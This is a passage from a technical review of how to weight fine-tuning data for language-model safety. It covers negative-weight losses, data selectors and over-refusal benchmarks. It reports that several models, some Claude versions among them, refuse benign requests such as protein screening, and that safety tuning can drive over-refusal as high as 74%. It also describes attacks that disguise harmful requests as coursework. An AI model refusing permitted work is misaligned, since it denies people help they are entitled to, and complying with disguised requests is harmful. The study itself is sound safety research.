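Their main method uses the earth mover distance, which measures how much it costs to turn one probability distribution into another when moving probability between tokens with similar meanings is cheap. An exact calculation would be slow, so the team maximised a simpler lower bound. For each token y of a harmful answer, the loss is:

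−‖e(y) − Σ π(v) e(v)‖

Here e(v) is the embedding of token v, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, scaled to length 1. The sum is the average embedding of the model's predictions, weighted by their probabilities. Lowering the loss moves that average away from the harmful token. If the harmful answer contains "poison", this loss also penalizes the similar word "toxin", whereas unlikelihood would let probability move from "poison" to "toxin". The distance can't exceed 2, so this loss has a lower bound.

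Lu and colleagues compared both losses with ordinary SFT on a stronger model's safe answers to the same toxic prompts. The table gives the number of harmful replies to 518 toxic test prompts.

| Model | Toxic prompts in training | Safe answers | Unlikelihood | Earth mover loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 1,000 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 7B | 100 | 80 | 55 | 5 |
| Llama 13B | 1,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
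| Llama 13B | 100 | 75 | 74 | 6 |

All three methods worked well with 1,000 examples, but only the earth mover loss worked well with 100, which is 0.5% of the Alpaca pairs. On a general test of answer quality, the earth mover loss also scored slightly above ordinary SFT for all four models, while unlikelihood scored below SFT for three of them.

The counts may overstate how well the negative losses work. OpenAI's moderation tool both selected the harmful training answers and evaluated the test replies, so the models learned to avoid the kind of text it flags. An earlier version of the tool had missed most of Qi and colleagues' harmful answers. After training on 100 safe answers, most of the harmful replies also came from a single test set, I-CoNa, which covers hateful speech.

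### Over-refusal and broken language

Lu and colleagues used XSTest to check whether training without any refusals avoids over-refusal. The test contains 250 harmless prompts that look toxic, such as one about killing a Python process, and 200 toxic ones. Early in training, the models rarely refused harmless prompts but were not yet safe. As they became safer, they refused more harmless prompts, and the results for all three methods fell along the same curve.

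Lu and colleagues' results support the claim that over-refusal can arise without refusals in the training data, so developers won't prevent it by replacing refusals with negative weights. Lu and colleagues go further than their results support when they conclude that refusals in the data don't cause over-refusal.

Lu and colleagues then tried to reduce over-refusal by adding 3,335 harmless prompts that contained toxic words, with helpful answers from another model, but Llama 7B became less safe. When they penalized harmful answers more heavily to compensate, the model started replying in languages other than English. They attribute this to the machine-written data, but the problem grew as the penalty increased, so the penalty is at least as plausible a cause.

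### Using the model's own answers as anchors

An older method, D2O, gives the model something to hold on to while it moves away from harmful text. Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Negating Negatives*, designed it because the preferred answers in human preference data are often harmful themselves. D2O uses people's labels only for the harmful answers. For each prompt, it also samples K answers from the model during training. With a single reference model, for simplicity, its loss is:

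−log σ(β × average of log ρ over the K sampled answers − α × log ρ of the harmful answer)

The loss falls when the sampled answers become more likely relative to the harmful one. The sampled answers also limit how far the model drifts, and averaging over several of them reduces the effect of a bad sample.

Duan and colleagues trained Alpaca 7B on about 14,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. A cost model scored how harmful the replies were, with lower scores meaning safer replies. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

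| Training | Harmfulness | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.36 | 38.6 |
| SFT on preferred answers | −0.35 | 33.2 |
| Plain push against harmful answers | 1.21 | 38.6 |
| DPO, preferred answers chosen by people | −1.02 | 38.6 |
| DPO, preferred answers sampled from the model | −2.97 | 38.6 |
| D2O | −4.27 | 38.7 |

The negative weight alone left the model's knowledge intact but hardly reduced harm, so that run probably ended well before any collapse. Replacing the human-preferred answers with sampled ones accounts for more of D2O's advantage over DPO than changing the loss does. The team also added moral instructions to some of the prompts when sampling, so the sampled answers, which served as anchors, also gave the model some safer answers to learn from. D2O's helpfulness score fell from −11.86 to −13.17. The cost model that measured harm was trained on the same family of data as the training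 pairs.

The experiment is therefore evidence for combining harmful answers with better ones. It gives little support to a negative weight on its own.

### Where the removed probability goes

The probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to 1, so lowering one raises others, and a negative weight alone doesn't determine which. That depends first on the softmax. When a plain negative update lowers one token's logit, it also raises every other token's logit in proportion to that token's current probability, so tokens that were already likely gain the most.

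Suppose a harmful training answer to the phishing request begins with "Dear", one of four first words the model could produce. The table shows one exaggerated step against "Dear", in which the learning rate times the strength of the push equals 1.

| First word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "Dear", which starts the email directly | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| "Sure", which leads to compliance | 0.70 | 0.82 |
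| "Sorry", which leads to a refusal | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| "Hmm" | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The step makes "Dear" less likely, but it also makes the model more likely to comply and less likely to refuse. If the probabilities of "Sure" and "Sorry" had been swapped, the probability of refusal would have risen to 0.82. The same kind of step can make a model safer or less safe, depending on what the model would otherwise have said.

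Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. It is most severe when training pushes against answers the model already gives a low probability. If the step had pushed against "Sure", the most likely word, its probability would have fallen from 0.70 to 0.60 and all three other words would have gained, with "Sorry" rising to 0.28. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images and text, calls the unlikely answers "easy negatives" and finds that DPO can keep pushing hard against them even when its loss on them is already small. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to reinforcement learning and defines a score for spotting damaging tokens before the update.

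In a real model, one update affects many tokens and prompts at once, and later updates may undo its effect. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore followed whole training runs in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*. They collected the finished model's answers to prompts it had not trained on, then used earlier checkpoints to calculate whether the negative part of each update moved the model towards or away from those answers.

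With NPO alone, the negative updates consistently moved the model towards its final answers, even though those answers did not appear in the loss. DPO also learns from good answers. On prompts from a related but separate dataset, its negative part first moved the model away from its final answers and only later towards them. On prompts like those in training, the negative part had no clear steering effect. In PPO and GRPO, two reinforcement learning methods, the negative part mostly counteracted the positive part.

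Moving away from the final answers was not necessarily harmful. When Wang and colleagues removed the negative part of DPO early in training, the finished model won fewer comparisons, so the negative part had apparently restrained training in a useful way. They then trained models with a schedule that emphasised good answers first and shifted the emphasis to bad ones later. These models did better than those trained with ordinary DPO.

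These experiments covered unlearning, helpfulness, reasoning and tool use. Weighted SFT with a few harmful pairs among many good ones resembles DPO more than NPO, because most of the updates are positive. A developer could introduce negative weights late, once the model is most likely to refuse harmful requests, but this would be extrapolating from helpfulness data.

### Other uses for harmful text

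A developer can also use harmful pairs without giving them a negative weight, to build a detector or to test the finished model.

To build a detector, the developer trains a separate copy of the model on harmful answers and never releases it. Text is probably harmful if this copy assigns it a much higher probability than a safe copy does. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (2026) uses such a copy to locate harmful tokens in training data, and tests how many unsafe answers are needed to train it. The model trained with the detector's help had an attack success rate (the share of harmful test prompts it complied with) of 14.3% when the detector used 2,500 unsafe answers, 14.5% with 1,000, 15.1% with 500 and 19.8% with 250. A few hundred varied examples are therefore almost enough, and any mistakes in them affect the final model only through the detector.

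Harmful pairs kept for testing must stay out of training, even with negative weights. Otherwise, the model may assign those answers a low probability only because it has learned to avoid their wording.

A developer can also protect a model's safety without using any harmful answers. *Two to Tango* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a pool of safety-related prompts paired with safe answers. During fine-tuning, the method selects the safe answers that the model fits poorly and that conflict most with the new task, and also pushes the model towards them.

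### When zero or a rewritten answer is better

A weight of zero is better than a negative one when the classifier may have flagged the pair wrongly, or when the model already gives the harmful answer a very low probability. In the second case, a bounded term would have almost no effect, and a plain negative weight would shift the answer's remaining probability towards the outputs that are already most likely.

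A rewritten answer is better than a negative weight when the model tends to comply and the dataset has no good reply to that kind of request. It directly raises the probability of a particular safe reply, which a negative weight can't do. Somebody still has to check the new answers, and a cost model can help. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* used one to filter the answers for its DPO data.

Lu and colleagues' results suggest that rewritten answers alone are not enough when there are few of them. With 100 toxic prompts, a model trained on safe answers gave far more harmful replies than one trained with the earth mover loss, though the gap was small with 1,000. A developer with few harmful pairs could combine the two methods by training on the safe answer with a weight of 1 and against the harmful one with a bounded loss.

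Sampling a few of the model's replies to the harmful request before training helps in choosing between a negative weight and deleting the pair. If the model complies, and a person has confirmed that the training answer is harmful, there is behavior to correct using a negative weight with a bounded effect. If the model already refuses, deleting the pair gives nearly the same result at less risk.

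## Why borderline educational pairs keep a small positive weight

Many of the pairs that a classifier flags have nothing wrong with them. A borderline pair deals with a sensitive subject, or uses words that suggest one, but its answer is legitimate. Three examples:

- A user asks why bleach and ammonia must never be mixed. The answer explains that the mixture gives off toxic gas and tells the user to get into fresh air.
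- A user asks how Charles Ponzi's 1920 investment fraud worked. The answer explains that Ponzi paid early investors with money from later ones.
- A user asks how to kill a frozen process on a computer. The answer gives the command.

These pairs carry different risks. The process question only shares a word with violent requests, so its answer should get full weight once someone notices why the classifier flagged it. The warning about cleaners could in principle help someone make the gas, although the bottles carry the same warning. The account of the fraud becomes riskier as it gets more detailed, and a version with a script for recruiting investors would amount to instructions for committing it.

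Neither a classifier's score nor a label such as Qwen3Guard's "controversial" distinguishes these cases, so a developer who can't read every pair has to choose one weight for a mixed group. The borderline explanation in the five-pair example got a weight of 0.28.

### The argument for a small weight

Suppose a developer removes every flagged pair about household chemicals but keeps the refusals of requests for poison gas. Every remaining pair that mentions bleach as a danger is a refusal. Training can lower the loss by linking refusal to the word "bleach" as well as to the wish to hurt someone, because no remaining pair penalises the link to the word. Negative weights on the flagged pairs would be worse, since they would train the model directly against giving the explanations in those pairs.

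Suppose a dataset has 100 refusals with a weight of 1 and 400 borderline explanations with a weight of w, and a model trained on it detects the subject but can't distinguish a safety question from a request for a weapon. The model's loss is lowest when its probability of refusing equals the refusals' share of the total weight, 100 / (100 + 400w). Suppose also that the classifier missed 20 harmful explanations among the 400.

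| Weight w | Probability of refusing | Total weight on the 20 harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 0.05 | 83% | 1 |
| 0.28 | 47% | 5.6 |
| 1 | 20% | 20 |

Raising the weight from 0 to 0.28 cuts the refusal rate by 53 percentage points. Raising it from 0.28 to 1 cuts the rate by only another 27 points and more than triples the weight on harmful answers. A real model can partly tell the two kinds of request apart, so its refusal rate would be lower at every weight.

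The case for a small weight depends on how benefit and harm change as the weight increases. If both grew in proportion to the weight, the best choice would always be full weight or zero, depending on which was larger. A small weight is best only if the first bit of weight brings most of the benefit, or if harm grows faster than the weight does. Qi and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments suggest that a small amount of data can also cause most of the harm, since ten harmful pairs did nearly as much damage to GPT-3.5 Turbo as a hundred. Those pairs were not mixed with refusals, however, so harm may grow differently in a mixed dataset.

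Supporters of a small weight tend to overlook that it also makes the model refuse more often. In the table, a model trained with borderline educational pairs weighted at 0.28 refuses more than twice as often as one trained with them at full weight.

### Measuring over-refusal

The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless but dangerous-looking prompts that a model refuses. XSTest measures it with hand-written prompts, while OR-Bench has 80,000 machine-generated ones. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) cites OR-Bench's finding that, across 32 models, safer models tended to over-refuse more.

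The rate and a matching test on harmful prompts each mean little without the other. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), a paper on how harmless fine-tuning data weakens safety, included a control model trained on refusals. The paper reports this control as unresolved because a model that refuses everything passes all of the paper's safety measures. Those measures can't show whether training preserved the model's safety or destroyed its ability to respond selectively.

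One remedy is to subtract the refusal rate on harmless prompts from the rate on harmful ones, a difference known as Youden's J. A model that refuses everything scores 100% − 100% = 0, and so does one that refuses nothing. But J still relies on a yes-or-no count of refusals, which treats hedged, partial help as plain compliance. Weidener and colleagues found that nine of 18 leading models often gave such help with risky biology prompts.

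### What happens when developers add more safety data

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) published an early measurement of the trade-off in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*. They fine-tuned LLaMA and Falcon models on 20,000 everyday pairs from Alpaca plus 100 to 2,000 safety pairs. The safety prompts came from people trying to provoke a chatbot into harmful replies, and GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the new answers, most of which were refusals.

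Without any safety pairs, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe replies to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions the team read. Adding 500 to 1,000 pairs made its replies much less harmful, and the paper's headline figure is 3% of the data. With 2,000 pairs, or 9%, the model gave exaggerated safety responses to more than half of 50 harmless XSTest prompts, which include questions like "Where can I shoot a photo?"

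Standard benchmarks didn't show this. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the model scored 77.2 with no safety pairs and 77.1 with 2,000. Bianchi and colleagues suspected that the training data had too few harmless prompts resembling dangerous ones, which borderline pairs supply, but they didn't test the idea.

Two years later, Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) reported diminishing returns at a larger scale in *Equilibrate RLHF*. They used DPO with about 260,000 general examples and varying amounts of safety data, and GPT-4 judged the safety of the replies. Bal-Safe is their own set of 10,000 hard prompts from a search app, and the last column averages 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and code.

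| Safety data for Llama 3 8B | Safe on BeaverTails | Safe on Bal-Safe | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.4% | 53.8% | 67.3 |
| 20,000 examples | 97.2% | 70.9% | 67.3 |
| 60,000 examples | 99.3% | 77.6% | 59.8 |
| 14,000 selected examples, new loss | 98.2% | 90.2% | 67.9 |

Tripling the safety data from 20,000 to 60,000 examples made the model somewhat safer and much worse at everything else. The selected set contained 10,000 examples with dangerous content but no malicious intent, 3,000 with malicious intent but no dangerous content, and 1,000 with both. The model trained on the selected set did far better on Bal-Safe, though the one trained on 60,000 examples was still safer on BeaverTails. Results for Qwen2 7B were similar.

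Tan and colleagues describe the model trained on 60,000 examples as "over safe", but their table doesn't measure over-refusal. Accuracy on grade-school maths fell from 82.8% to 72.7%, and few maths problems look dangerous, so the extra data probably also did some harm to the model's general ability. They also used a different loss with the selected set, so it is hard to say how much the selection itself helped.

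### Refusing part of a topic

The most direct evidence for keeping borderline pairs comes from López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*. They trained Qwen3-8B to refuse political manipulation, propaganda and targeted persuasion while still answering factual questions about politics. For example, the model should answer a question about the Australian Border Force's role in the country's 2020 refugee policy, but refuse a request to argue that the force's enforcement of the policy was malicious. Many people would call the second request ordinary opinion writing, and the paper accepts that whoever deploys the model must choose where to draw this line.

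The team wrote about 40,000 political prompts that the policy forbids, had the model generate refusals to them, and trained it on those refusals. After four passes through this refusal-only data, the model refused 84.75% of forbidden political prompts, up from 9.47%. Its rate of unsafe replies on three general safety tests fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, but its over-refusal rate on XSTest rose from 2% to 74%. Most XSTest prompts have nothing to do with politics, so the model had learned to refuse prompts far outside the subject of its training data.

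The team then made boundary pairs, in which a harmful prompt and a harmless one share a subject but differ in what the user wants. Adding 4,986 of the harmless prompts to an otherwise similar training run cut over-refusal on 1,539 held-out harmless prompts from 32.94% to 4.16%. Refusals of the matching harmful prompts fell from 91.88% to 87.72%, so J rose from 59 to 84 points. Changing only the random seed could shift refusals of harmful prompts by about three points, so their decline is barely larger than noise, while the drop in over-refusal is far larger.

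A second experiment repeated the comparison on two models, with general harmless data already in the mixture. The added boundary prompts made up about a tenth of the training data.

| Model | Harmless boundary prompts refused | Harmful boundary prompts refused | XSTest over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.0% → 4.6% | 90.6% → 87.8% | 13.2% → 13.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 82.0% → 28.7% | 85.3% → 81.0% | 18.0% → 19.2% |

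Training on harmless political prompts eliminated over-refusal on politics but did not reduce it on XSTest. Likewise, borderline pairs about chemistry probably won't prevent over-refusal of questions about fraud, so a developer needs borderline pairs for every subject on which the data contains many refusals.

López-Ávila and colleagues built a separate set of 11,955 prompts that only sound dangerous, covering 18 types such as figures of speech and violent verbs applied to objects. Training on this set sharply reduced over-refusal on XSTest. The paper's main text reports fewer unsafe replies than with refusal-only training, but a figure caption contradicts this and reports more.

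The source of the harmless answers also mattered. When the team replaced answers from an outside dataset with ones that Qwen3-8B wrote itself and a classifier confirmed were not refusals, over-refusal on XSTest fell from 15.2% to 5.2% in one setting and from 25.2% to 4.4% in another. The rate of unsafe replies rose modestly.

These results support keeping borderline pairs, but the training differed from weighted SFT. On harmless prompts, the loss was a KL penalty like the one in dynamic safety shaping, which preserves good answers the model already gives but can't teach it new ones. A developer starting from a purely pretrained model would have few good answers to preserve.

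### Over-refusal in current models

In May 2026, Weidener and colleagues tested 19 models on 141 protein-design prompts, in groups of three that share a task but differ in target. One group asks for proteins that bind to a human receptor, a tuberculosis protein and a bacterial toxin, which the benchmark classes as benign, borderline and dual-use respectively. Overall refusal rates ranged from under 1% for DeepSeek V3.2 to about 95% for Kimi K2.6. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65% lower than that of earlier versions, and it was no better at catching dual-use prompts, which suggests it refused more of the benign ones.

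A low refusal rate doesn't necessarily show good judgement. DeepSeek V3.2 refused only one of 75 attempts at a separate set of clearly harmful prompts, while Grok 4.20 refused all 75 and had the best J on the main benchmark (0.787). J also has a weakness, because it counts refusing a dual-use prompt as correct even though the request may have a beneficial use. For example, a protein that binds to a toxin could be the start of an antidote.

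More recent models still refuse harmless biology tasks. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a test in which models had to screen protein sequences for danger. Claude Sonnet 5 declined to screen 37 of 100 benign stand-ins and Claude Opus 4.8 declined 18, while Claude Haiku 4.5 screened them all. The two larger models also declined most of the toxin stand-ins, which is arguably also a mistake, because the purpose of the test was to find toxins.

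Over-refusal is less of a problem outside biology. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 has among the lowest over-refusal rates on benign requests of any recent model. However, Anthropic also found that on cybersecurity tasks in its coding tool, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused benign ones more often.

Training data may not cause all of these refusals. Almost all of the Anthropic models' refusals in RefusalBench had the same reason code, and Weidener and colleagues attribute them to the service they used to access the models, not to the models' weights. Anthropic says that the separate classifiers guarding Claude Fable 5.1 will continue to block some benign and borderline uses out of caution. Reweighting SFT pairs would not change such a filter, so a developer should measure over-refusal on the model without it.

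### Judging the answer and not the request

OpenAI's safe-completions training, the method behind the multiplied reward described earlier, addresses the same problem without weighting pairs. Yuan and colleagues illustrate a weakness of refusal training with OpenAI's o3, which gave full details in response to a dry technical question about igniting pyrotechnic material from a distance, then refused a blunter request for the same details. The wording changed the intent that o3 inferred, but not the information requested. GPT-5, trained with the new method, withheld the figures even when given the dry version and offered safety standards and a checklist of questions for suppliers.

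The supervised stage teaches three kinds of response: a direct answer for harmless requests, a high-level answer without operational detail for restricted subjects, and a refusal that suggests an alternative. OpenAI also changed the test in its policy on wrongdoing from whether the user wanted advice on committing a crime to whether the answer would make the crime materially easier. The policy therefore permits a broad overview of how car thieves work. Intent still matters, since a user who announces a plan to hurt people should get a refusal even for information that the policy otherwise allows.

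In the reinforcement learning stage, severity lowers the safety score, and the reward is that score times helpfulness. With invented scores, four answers to a question about car theft might fare like this:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step instructions | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Overview of known methods | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Refusal with advice on protecting a car | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
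| Bare refusal | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The bare refusal gets only a slightly higher reward than the instructions, and the overview gets a far higher reward than either, so training moves the model towards the overview. A reward for safety alone, as in the Qwen3 experiment, would have been the same for the last three answers.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, which they sorted into benign, dual-use and malicious. On dual-use prompts, GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers 9 percentage points more often than o3, and its safe answers were also more helpful. The two models differ in many other ways, but safety on dual-use prompts also improved in a controlled comparison where only the safety training changed, with a small gain in helpfulness. In that comparison, the model trained with the method did slightly worse on malicious requests about crime. The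 team plays down this result because the added failures were probably mild.

On 620 prompts related to biological risk, the controlled model was as safe as its refusal-trained counterpart and scored about half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Among the production models, a grader rated the potential harm as moderate or high in 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers to these prompts and 42.7% of o3's.

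These results show that a model can learn to answer part of a sensitive question, and that it can be safe without refusing whole subjects. They don't show how large a weight should be. A weight only changes how strongly the model learns a supplied answer.

### The case against

Educational framing can disguise a harmful request. Yuan and colleagues describe attacks that present a request as coursework or security research, then move step by step from general discussion to materials, quantities and working code. Instruction datasets built from real conversations will contain some attacks that succeeded. If the phrase "for my chemistry class" lowers a pair's score into the borderline band, even a small positive weight trains the model to accept that excuse. A developer can guard against this by removing the stated purpose from the instruction, scoring the pair again, and basing the weight on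 the higher of the two scores.

Mild answers may also be dangerous in combination. Twenty pairs could each explain one harmless-looking step of a dangerous process, and a classifier that scores one pair at a time would pass them all. The tests in this section wouldn't catch this either, because they grade one reply at a time. Having someone read borderline pairs grouped by subject would help, as would capping each group's total weight.

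This objection is strongest for specialist material that is rare in the pretraining data, where the model may learn something new even from pairs with a small weight. If pretraining has covered the subject, the pairs add little information, and the main danger is that the model learns to comply with harmful requests, an effect Qi and colleagues found. Overviews and warnings do little to train that behavior.

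### A small weight against the alternatives

None of the studies in this section isolated the effect of the small weight. Bianchi and colleagues and Tan and colleagues changed the amount of safety data, López-Ávila and colleagues added harmless prompts, and OpenAI changed the reward. To test the weight properly, researchers would train the same model on the same pairs with the borderline weight at 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 1, keeping the size of the training steps equal. They would also plant some harmful answers among the borderline pairs to measure the harm from wrong labels alongside over-refusal.

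A tenth of the data was enough to repair most of the over-refusal on politics, which is the closest thing to evidence for a small weight. About 5,000 pairs at full weight have the same total weight as about 18,000 at 0.28, which suggests that borderline pairs don't need much weight in total. The comparison is loose because the politics prompts had their own loss.

Full weight is better for any pair that a competent person has read and approved. The small weight accounts for doubt about the label, and without that doubt it only wastes good data. But reviewing 5,000 pairs at two minutes each takes about 167 hours, and a toxicologist's time is expensive. Reviewing a random sample from each subject costs less, and it may show that some subjects contain almost no harmful answers, so all their pairs can get full weight.

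Zero weight protects against wrong labels and does little harm when the data has few refusals on the subject or when approved pairs already cover it. It is a bad choice when refusals are plentiful. Qwen3-8B refused only 2% of XSTest prompts before its refusal-only training, so it could already answer and the training suppressed that ability. Removing refusals as well wouldn't fully prevent over-refusal, since Lu and colleagues saw it in models trained without any refusals. Tan and colleagues exclude tokens with near-average rewards from the loss, so that small errors in the reward don't flip a token from good to bad. But the model still learns from the other tokens in those answers, whereas it learns nothing from a pair with zero weight.

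Rewriting the answer at a safer level of detail addresses the risk more directly than giving the pair a small weight. The account of Ponzi's fraud can keep the explanation of why investors believed it but leave out any sales script, and the rewritten pair can have a weight of 1. OpenAI produces its supervised examples in a similar way. It shows a model the policy, asks for an answer that follows it, and filters the results. López-Ávila and colleagues' results suggest letting the model being trained write the new answers, provided it is already good enough.

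Some answers are no longer useful once rewritten. A nurse who asks for the maximum safe dose of a drug needs the number, not a general paragraph about the dangers of overdose. For pairs like that, the developer should pay for expert review, or keep the original answer at a small weight until an expert has reviewed it.

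## Weights computed from the model being trained

The damage a pair does depends on both its text and the model trained on it, particularly how firmly that model already refuses harmful requests. Classifiers, cost models and human experts judge only the text. Alpaca and Dolly contain little that a classifier would flag, yet training on them weakened refusals in the experiments described earlier. Several research teams therefore score each pair using the losses, internal activations or gradients of the model being trained.

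### Ordinary pairs do uneven damage

In 2024 He, Xia and Henderson showed that a small part of an ordinary dataset can cause most of the harm. They computed each pair's gradient, which gives the direction that training on the pair would push the model's parameters. They then looked for pairs whose gradients resembled those of harmful answers but not those of refusals. According to the summary by Reddy, Abbas and colleagues in *Follow the Gradient* (2026), training on 100 such pairs raised the attack success rate to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random pairs. None of the 100 selected pairs had harmful content, and many were lists or maths questions. However, Li and colleagues later found that structured answers usually made a model safer.

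This ranking doesn't work on every model. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used it to sort Dolly into five groups of 1,000 pairs, from riskiest to safest, and fine-tuned a separate model on each group. With Llama 3.1 8B, attack success rates fell with each safer group, from 56.6% to 16.9%. With Qwen3-8B, the group ranked riskiest had the lowest rate, 3.5%, and the middle group had the highest, 38.7%.

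*DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared the two ends of several rankings. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's attack success rate on HarmBench after fine-tuning on the 1,000 riskiest or the 1,000 safest pairs. The rate was 9.5% before fine-tuning and rose to 14.0% with random Alpaca pairs and 13.0% with random Dolly pairs.

| Ranking | Alpaca, riskiest | Alpaca, safest | Dolly, riskiest | Dolly, safest |
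|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataShield | 32.0% | 0.0% | 85.0% | 1.5% |
| LARF | 30.0% | 0.0% | 77.0% | 2.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 19.5% | 11.0% | 38.0% | 48.0% |

DataShield and LARF both use activations from the model being trained. Llama Guard 3 uses only the text, and training on the Dolly pairs it scored as safest damaged the model's safety more than training on those it scored as riskiest.

Llama Guard's scores don't depend on the model being trained, so the effect of the same pairs can also be compared across models. Training on its 1,000 riskiest Dolly pairs took Llama 3.1 to 38.0%, but Llama 3 to 84.5% and Qwen2.5 to 83.5%. On those last two models, the classifier at least got the order right, though training on its safest pairs still took them to 54.5% and 36.0%.

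In Dolly, the pairs that DataShield ranked riskiest were mostly open questions and brainstorming with long answers, such as a reply to "What are your views on parenting?" The pairs it ranked safest were mostly classification, extraction and questions about a supplied passage. One of these asks whether cats have wings. Training on the safest pairs made both Llama models safer than before training, while Qwen2.5 became slightly less safe on two of three tests. The Llama models' improvement may partly reflect their very short replies. Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether the models stayed useful.

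### Learned selectors

*SEAL* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) learns the weights by optimisation. It needs the fine-tuning dataset, a set of trusted safe answers and a model that has already had safety training. Every pair gets its own adjustable weight, which is always positive.

The optimisation has two levels. At the inner level, the model trains on the weighted pairs. At the outer level, SEAL adjusts the weights so that the model resulting from this training fits the safe answers as well as possible. Solving this exactly would take a full training run for every change in the weights, so SEAL trains two copies of the model side by side. Copy A learns from the safe answers and the weighted pairs, and copy B learns from the weighted pairs alone. SEAL then updates each pair's weight according to a gap:

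gap = loss under A − loss under B

Suppose a phishing email has a loss of 2.0 under A and 1.2 under B. The gap of 0.8 means that learning the safe answers made the email harder to fit, so SEAL lowers its weight. A soup recipe with losses of 1.1 and 1.2 has a gap of −0.1, so SEAL raises its weight slightly. When the weights have settled, the developer uses them only to rank the pairs, then fine-tunes as usual on the top-ranked share.

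A lighter version saves memory by dropping copy B and treating its loss as zero, assuming that a large model could fit every pair perfectly. But the gap then equals the loss under A, so a difficult but sound answer looks the same as one that conflicts with safety.

Shen and colleagues tested SEAL on 90,000 pairs from SlimOrca, a general instruction dataset, mixed with 22,000 potentially unsafe ones. On the harmful requests in HEx-PHI, GPT-4 preferred the answers of the resulting Llama 3 8B model to those of a model trained on all the data 69.3% of the time. Against the same baseline, a model trained on randomly selected data scored 56.3%, and SEAL combined with added safety demonstrations scored 77.3%. Because GPT-4 only compared pairs of answers, these percentages don't show how often any of the models complied.

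SEAL learns a separate weight for each pair, so it can't score a new pair without further training. Its running time is hard to estimate, since Zhang and colleagues needed 40 hours on two GPUs to rank 10,000 pairs, while another team needed less than five minutes for 5,000.

### Distances to safe and harmful examples

*Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* (2026), the other team's paper, introduces Safety Optimal Transport (SOT). SOT uses an earth mover distance, as Lu and colleagues' loss did, but between whole sets of pairs instead of between tokens. Moving weight from one pair to another adds more to the distance when the model's activations for the two pairs differ more.

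SOT takes the fine-tuning dataset, 50 trusted examples of the same task and 5,000 harmful pairs from BeaverTails. It reads the activations from the last layer of the aligned model before fine-tuning. It then looks for non-negative weights, adding up to 1, that minimise:

(1 − λ) × distance to safe set − λ × distance to harmful set

With the paper's λ of 0.5, a weighted dataset at a distance of 0.30 from the safe set and 0.50 from the harmful set scores 0.15 − 0.25 = −0.10. If moving some weight from a phishing email to a recipe changes the distances to 0.25 and 0.55, the score falls to −0.15, so SOT makes the move.

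After 250 rounds of this, SOT keeps the 4,000 pairs with the highest weights out of 5,000 and fine-tunes on them with renormalised weights. The tests of each part used Llama 3.1 8B and SlimOrca data in which 10% of the pairs were harmful. DeepSeek-V3 judged the replies to 1,000 harmful requests.

| Training | Harmful replies |
|---|---|
| All pairs, equal weights | 42.6% |
| Random 80% of pairs | 36.0% |
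| SOT weights, no cut | 37.7% |
| SOT cut, equal weights | 20.5% |
| SOT cut and weights | 19.7% |

The cut produces nearly all of the effect. This is partly because the renormalisation formula makes each final weight proportional to e^w, where w is the original weight. The original weights average 1/5,000, so a pair with ten times the average weight ends up with only 0.2% more influence than an average one. The paper's plots show weights of around 1, so the code may rescale them first, but even then a typical safe pair would count only about 1.3 times as much as a typical harmful one.

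The choice of safe examples is critical. Replacing the 50 task examples with general safe answers from BeaverTails raised harmful replies to 54.3%, worse than with no defence. Those answers probably resemble the harmful pairs in subject, so favouring data similar to them also favours harmful pairs. Using the harmful set alone also works poorly. A version that only favoured data unlike the harmful set gave a low weight to a refusal to reveal a singer's home address, and 44.1% of the resulting model's replies were harmful.

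On grade-school maths data, SOT reduced harmful replies from 40.3% to 7.4%. DSIR, an older method that compares word statistics, reduced them to 7.6%, because harmful chat looks so unlike maths that simple methods can find it. On SlimOrca, where harmful chat is harder to tell apart from the other data, DSIR reached 23.5%, but its selection took five seconds, compared with 11 minutes for SOT. SEAL reached 36.1% on SlimOrca, no better than random selection.

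### Internal activations

As a model reads text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Three methods score pairs directly from these activations, without learning a weight for each pair.

SAFT, which Choi, Du and Li published in 2024, finds the directions in which the model's activations on the dataset vary most and removes the pairs that stand out along them. It is very fast, taking seven seconds in the SOT paper's comparison, but it relies on harmful pairs forming a distinct group. In that comparison, 39.5% of the model's replies were harmful after SAFT filtering, more than after random removal. This is puzzling, because the same paper reports that SAFT had found most of the harmful pairs once it had removed 20% of the data.

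LARF, from *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, first finds the layer that most affects refusals. It scales each layer's parameters slightly up or down and counts how many refusals change on a set of prompts that models tend to over-refuse. At the most sensitive layer, it averages the activations of unsafe and safe reference pairs separately. A training pair's score is its similarity to the unsafe average minus its similarity to the safe average.

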